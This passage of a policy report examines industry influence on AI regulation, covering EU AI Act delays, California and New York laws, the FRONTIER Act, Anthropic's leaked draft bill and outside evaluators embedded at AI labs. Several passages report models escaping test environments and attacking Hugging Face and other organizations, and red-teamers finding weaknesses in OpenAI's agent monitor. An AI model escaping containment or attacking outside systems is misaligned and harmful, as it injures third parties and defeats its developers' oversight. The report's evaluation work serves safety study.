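In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to delay some of the largest parts. The final version took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the Act's duties were due to begin.

| Duties | Original date | New date |
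|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, enforced a year later | Unchanged |

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. This was a real problem, because a company told to make its system accurate and robust, with no agreed way to measure either, will probably spend its money on lawyers instead of on improving the system. However, Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found the technology industry had an outsized influence on the standards. The lateness of the standards was therefore not entirely outside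 companies' control, though this does not show that companies caused it.

Parliament and the member states also tightened parts of the package. They gave companies less extra time to label AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*), and they banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

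The delay for critical infrastructure is probably the most important one for catastrophic risk, because a faulty system there could cut off power or water to many people. Developers of the underlying models still have to assess their risks, so the package did not create the arrangement that France, Germany and Italy had wanted. But a model developer usually cannot foresee how a power company will connect the model to its equipment, and the rules meant to cover that have been delayed by 16 months.

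### Capture, bargaining or repair

Birhane and colleagues make the broadest case that industry has captured AI rules in Europe and elsewhere. They found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations over the Act and three global AI summits. The count does not measure how much influence these reported tactics had.

The results also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They chose 25 from a collection that they and their colleagues had put together, and found 75 more through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The Reuters figure would be too low if lobbying were common but Reuters rarely wrote about it, and the figure for the collection would be too high if the researchers had mostly saved articles about lobbying.

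Two researchers labeled each of the 100 articles separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might not have chosen the same labels. One of the mechanisms is a government "adopting industry framing", and a reader of a news article will often struggle to tell whether a government gave in to an industry or was persuaded by a good argument.

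The 2023 push against binding rules comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for corrosive capture. Mistral's aim was clear, it had unusually good access to the French government, and the plan would have removed protections against serious harm. But the attempt mostly failed. The drafting of the code looks more like ordinary bargaining, in which companies won some changes and lost on outside evaluation. The simplification package is the hardest to classify. It fixed a real problem in a way the industry had asked for, but the Commission could instead have kept the dates for the simplest duties while the standards were being finished.

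### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Officials can learn a lot from such talks, but cultural capture can also start with regular private contact with a few companies.

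The office is small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can appoint independent experts to help with evaluations, which makes it less dependent on what the companies choose to tell it.

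The first hard case concerns two of the code's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

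In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission does not look captured if it is preparing to investigate two of the leading developers within months of gaining its powers, but it has not yet fined anyone.

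The companies have a serious legal defense, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody has settled whether that includes a test that was supposed to stay inside the lab. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

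### Could compliance give false assurance?

A company that signs the code promises to follow certain procedures, but its signature does not certify that any model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had both signed a year before their incidents. A hospital or bank would be wrong to treat a signature as proof of safety, but there is no good evidence that customers have dropped their own checks because of the code. The code is also much less visible to them than a AAA rating was to a bond investor.

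Incident reports could mislead people more easily. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in the future may not have to be reported. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model's escape might not count if it did no damage. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 harmed nobody, yet it was a warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. If companies report only incidents that cause harm, a year without reports could mean either that their models are safe or that near misses went unreported.

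European officials may be the people most at risk of false assurance. The EU says its rules already give regulators the tools to deal with increasingly capable models, but legal experts doubt that they do (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the research exemption covers the summer's incidents, the law has a gap at the stage when developers know least about what a new model can do, and officials who believed the law was sufficient would have had little reason to close it.

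Even so, the Act has probably lowered the risk a little compared with having no such law. Without it, the companies would have run the same tests, but the Commission would have had no right to demand an explanation when the tests went wrong. A critic who claims that the Act made Europe less safe would need evidence that it stopped governments or customers from taking a stronger precaution. The best candidate so far is a stricter law, which European officials have not proposed.

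## US state laws and the rival federal bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its first binding rules for frontier developers came from the states. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024, and a milder one became law in 2025. New York passed a strict bill and softened it before it took effect. AI companies and their investors lobbied on these bills and spent large sums on elections, and many wanted Congress to override the states. By October 2026 Congress had two rival texts to consider, one drafted by Anthropic.

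### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have needed the ability to shut such a model down, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Outside auditors would have checked the developer every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

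Anthropic proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" in a letter to lawmakers, which is quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The state would have punished companies for causing catastrophes instead of telling them how to avoid doing so. Deterrence works poorly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's requests, dropping a proposed agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

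Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That argument is fair, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also has a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and it puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

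SB 53 requires those developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following the EU's code or a federal agreement.

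In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies want something close to this from a law. Such a law can still be useful, because a company under pressure from rivals can no longer quietly drop those practices. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for not requiring anyone outside a company to check that it follows its plan. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough." The law also gives companies a reason to commit to less, since it mainly punishes them for breaking their own commitments.

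### New York: the RAISE Act before and after signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that some key definitions were too vague to comply with and that a company might be punished before it could correct a fault.

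Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as agreed at signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
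| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The smaller fines probably mattered less than they seem, because a developer with $10 billion in annual sales takes in $30 million in about a day and $3 million in less than three hours, so neither fine would deter it much. Losing the ban on dangerous releases was the bigger change. The original text would have let a court consider whether a model was safe enough to release, but under the final text it can consider only whether the company published a plan, followed it and told the truth about it.

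Both states therefore began with a rule about outcomes and ended with a rule about disclosure, after companies had lobbied in that direction. This fits corrosive capture, but an official could honestly have preferred disclosure, since in 2024 and 2025 there was no agreed test for an "unreasonable" risk from an AI model. Both laws are better than no law, so any capture here was weak by Carpenter and Moss's definitions.

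### Campaign money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light, national AI rules. It raised about $125 million by the end of the year. The group named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target and reportedly planned to spend $10 million or more against him. Its early advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and hardly mentioned AI, perhaps because his AI law was popular.

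Meta separately committed about $65 million to state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. After the November elections, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well, though the issue of AI seemed to decide few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

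Stigler's theory would predict the industry's spending, but it does less well at predicting that a leading company like Anthropic would fund the other side. Anthropic may believe in the rules, or it may expect to cope with them better than its rivals would, and the donation fits both explanations. Election results don't fully measure the influence of this spending. A legislator in another state who sees a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign may decide not to write an AI bill, whether or not the colleague wins.

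### Attempts to override the states

Preemption would spare the industry from fighting in 50 legislatures. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei argued against a freeze of that length and called for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. On July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That autumn supporters tried again to pass preemption in the annual defense bill and failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

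The 2025 freeze offered almost nothing in place of the state laws it would have blocked, so it is the clearest case in which industry-backed policy could have left the public worse off than doing nothing. The 2026 attempts, by contrast, paired preemption with federal rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

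IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the draft appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires outside audits, and that it expanded this idea into assessments twice a year by licensed private bodies. The draft calls these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The same month, a frontier developer published its own blueprint, which centered on a compulsory government test before a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the testers could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if they missed a deadline. A drug, by contrast, still needs the FDA's approval after a deadline passes. Under the blueprint, a regulator with too few staff to meet its deadlines would let models through by default, so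 a company could weaken oversight by lobbying against the regulator's budget.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with members of both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

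| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit |
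| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier. One that had spent $12 billion on its models but earned only $2 billion would be "large". It would need an auditor to check that it followed its own plan, but not an IVO to judge whether the plan was good enough. A research company with almost no sales could avoid even the audit, however capable its models were.

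A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise any of these thresholds but cannot lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted". This is odd, because the same clause says the thresholds should cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Its developer would then fall outside the law altogether unless Congress amended it, and the Commerce Department could not use the bill's emergency power against that model.

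There is a reasonable case for the one-way rule, because it would prevent entry-barrier capture in which large companies persuade an agency to extend expensive duties to their smaller competitors. But it would still allow corrosive capture, because companies could lobby the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds until the duties no longer applied to them.

The bill covers near misses more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. It requires a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model or someone steals its weights, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's reporting deadline is shorter than the 15 days in the June draft.

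### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson confirmed it and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Safety advocates reacted angrily. Journalist Shakeel Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison with the FRONTIER Act, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds some of the terms.

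| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department assess very large developers; unlicensed auditors check compliance at large ones | Evaluators register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who pays | The developer hires both. An auditor's fee cannot depend on the result; the Under Secretary writes the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
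| Power to make rules | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order that takes effect at once; a court can review it later | The department must first persuade a federal court |
| Preemption | State rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Much the same, and states and their courts also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

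Under both texts, the government can intervene only if there is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Evaluators who compete on leniency

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reports. The ban on fees that depend on results would not prevent this, because a developer could still hire someone else next time, just as bond issuers could switch rating agencies. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. The report would cost the evaluator $2 million in expected income the following year, even though this year's fee was fixed.

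Licensing can help by keeping out the worst evaluators. Suppose there are ten evaluators, and the weakest finds a dangerous flaw 50% of the time, the next 55%, and so on up to 95%. If developers all choose the weakest, half of the dangerous flaws get through. If the government licenses only those with at least an 80% success rate, developers can still choose the weakest of them, but only a fifth of the flaws get through. This assumes the government can tell how good an evaluator is, which is hard when disasters are rare and the evaluators know more than the officials.

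The FRONTIER Act makes some effort to address that problem. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing evaluators without writing technical standards into law, so that their methods can change with the technology.

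Other parts of the bill weaken that discipline. The developer still chooses its IVO, and Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as a way to build a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might encourage good evaluators to enter a business where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason for careless ones to improve.

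The IVO's standard is also looser than it sounds. The IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing a million people and expected benefits of $200 billion. At $10 million per life, close to the values US agencies use, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The bill does not require this calculation, and the Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments. But a developer will usually estimate its product's benefits more generously than anyone else, and an IVO that wants to keep its client has little reason to dispute the estimate.

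### A court test that counts one side

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to present its own detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

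Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, and blocking it for three months would cost its developer and users $1 billion. A judge who weighed both would block the model, but the draft requires judges to count the $1 billion without instructing them to weigh it against the $2 billion. The judge would not be ignoring the danger, because the department would already have had to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk above the legal threshold. But a risk to 51 people meets that threshold just as a risk to millions does. Judges also usually consider the public interest before issuing an order, and some would probably do so here whatever the draft said.

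Delay could matter more than the legal test. A model would stay in use while the court heard the case, and if the developer had published its weights, people could copy them and no order could recall the copies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that took effect when the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The order could cover training and internal use as well as release.

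Weak evaluation and weak blocking would make each other worse, and a lenient evaluator would undermine even a strong power to block. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. As an illustration with invented figures, if evaluators report half of the dangerous models and courts block 60% of those, the system stops only 30%. If evaluators report 80% and the government blocks 90% of those, it stops 72%.

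### A fixed law in place of ones that change

State laws have improved by building on each other. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California had, and Illinois added outside audits. In September 2026 Massachusetts was considering a bill to require independent evaluations every four months, and Anthropic reportedly broke with other large technology companies over it (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). If Congress had made California's law, SB 53, the permanent national standard in 2025, the later ideas would probably have made no progress.

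Either bill would end this process for the subjects it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as examples of what the FRONTIER Act's sponsors mean to displace. The sponsors dropped the three-year limit that was in their June draft, so preemption would last until Congress repealed it. For incident reports, the preemption clause applies to developers of any AI model, including those too small for the federal duties. A state might therefore be unable to require a report from a company that is also exempt from federal reporting.

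The FRONTIER Act at least lets officials strengthen some of the federal rules. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could do so, although Anthropic thinks the technology is advancing very quickly. Either bill could leave people less safe than they are now, most clearly by blocking future state laws. Even if a federal law were stricter than every state law when it passed, within a few years it could be weaker than the laws states would otherwise have adopted.

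Flexible rules are also risky because officials who can strengthen them can usually weaken them too. The FCC withdrew its security ruling for phone companies after ten months, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is rewriting rules that took decades to develop. A fixed law would be harder for a captured agency to undo. It would be better still if Congress set a minimum standard that the agency and the states could exceed but not weaken. Companies would then have the added cost of following different rules in different states, but that cost would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

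### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic had publicly taken a different position. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported in June that the company wanted state laws left alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal one. In its framework that month, Anthropic (2026) added that any preemption should be narrow and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models.

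After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that the draft was an attempt to turn the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The thresholds for harm came from California law, and Cimino agreed that they probably needed another look.

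Cimino compared the court process for blocking a model to the one for urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and that even under the workplace law a judge can order a temporary halt before hearing from the company. Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the government would keep a fast way to act, and the slow court process would do much less harm. But according to Stanciuc, the draft would stop any other agency or official from suspending a model, which would replace an existing safeguard with a weaker one.

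In December Amodei said that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's endorsement in October. It makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei wants, but the offices that received the draft would naturally have taken it as the company's position.

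The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim credits it with good rules on security at AI companies and provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. Congress has not adopted the draft, so it is not capture. If Congress adopted it, corrosive capture would be unusually easy to argue, because the regulated company wrote the text.

### Guarding against political abuse

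Anthropic had recently faced an arbitrary government decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on its newest models, Mythos and Fable, and in effect forced them offline. The department gave no official explanation at first, and lawmakers from both parties asked whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers*). According to S&P Global, a department official later conceded that such orders do not necessarily go through the usual review by several agencies. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

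The power to halt a model is itself open to capture. A company with friends in the administration could have a competitor's model suspended in the name of safety, much as AT&T invoked "harm to the network" against its rivals. A president could also threaten to use the power against a company that refused an unrelated demand. Such abuse could increase the risk of a catastrophe if it punished cautious developers or led people to ignore safety orders. Requiring a judge to approve a halt in advance helps protect against this abuse.

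The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders without waiting for a judge, but it tries to limit their abuse. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire within 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless renewed. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days after the order was issued.

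But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. An administration could therefore take a model off the market for up to 45 days on weak evidence and then let the order lapse. That could seriously damage a small company with one product. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the order take effect at once and requiring a judge to review it within a few days. The judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it in use. This would address most of Anthropic's concern without leaving a dangerous model in use during the review.

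The Institute for Law & AI drew a similar lesson from the Fable episode. It called the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, because it would deal with the risks in a transparent and legally sound way. Doing nothing would not protect companies from political pressure, since the government has already shown that it can block a model with its existing powers.

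### After the elections

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the act as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft has no sponsor or bill number.

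Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold (Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*). If the report is accurate, one company's objections were enough to delay a bipartisan bill. Whether that influence amounts to capture depends on whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or stronger bill.

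Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump would have to sign any such bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. Until one becomes law, the state laws remain in force, and the Commerce Department can still restrict a model with export controls, as it did in June.

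## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

While Congress debates who should check AI developers, two of the largest have voluntarily begun letting outside evaluators in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools to staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. A month later OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organizations. METR has shown that one of Anthropic's public statements was misleading, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

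### What evaluators do and what makes them independent

An outside evaluator tries to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, and whether the company's safeguards would catch it. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is far too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it.

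An evaluator inside the company can examine unfinished models and training records, ask engineers what worries them, and test the company's own defenses. METR's *Updates* describe how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents for misbehavior. They found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found with only the public product.

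Whether outsiders can trust the results depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company. A company that pays its evaluator can hire a different one next time, as bond issuers could with rating agencies, and it can still cut off an unpaid evaluator's access. It can also steer an evaluation without changing the conclusions by agreeing only to questions it expects to answer well. Later, it can redact the evidence or delay publication until after the model's release. An evaluator with no right to publish can only advise the company, as a consultant would.

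### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two. Six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

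In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI too. But Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of OpenAI's four assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with "employee-like" access | Selected models, records and employees; no access to internal Slack messages |
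| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Questions | METR's first major assessment covered how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | OpenAI agrees a separate scope with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published that assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
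| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce cannot report results on internal-only models |

Before signing the agreements, OpenAI set out what it wanted assessors to test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wanted time to fix problems before anyone published them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that hackers could exploit. But if the company releases the model in the meantime, its customers take the risk without knowing about it.

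The evaluators have different jobs. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count it as an independent check.

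The rules on talking to employees are the most worrying part. Apollo Research can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far. Apollo Research also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. This keeps office gossip out of a public report, but an engineer who wants to warn the evaluators that a safeguard isn't working would have to expect the company to find out.

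OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Some of its terms are already good. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much harder to defend, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

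### What METR found at Anthropic

In its first major assessment at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

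The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's main evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

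These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, so the models may have improved less at messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

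METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

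The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, which the company privately thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. These omissions mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

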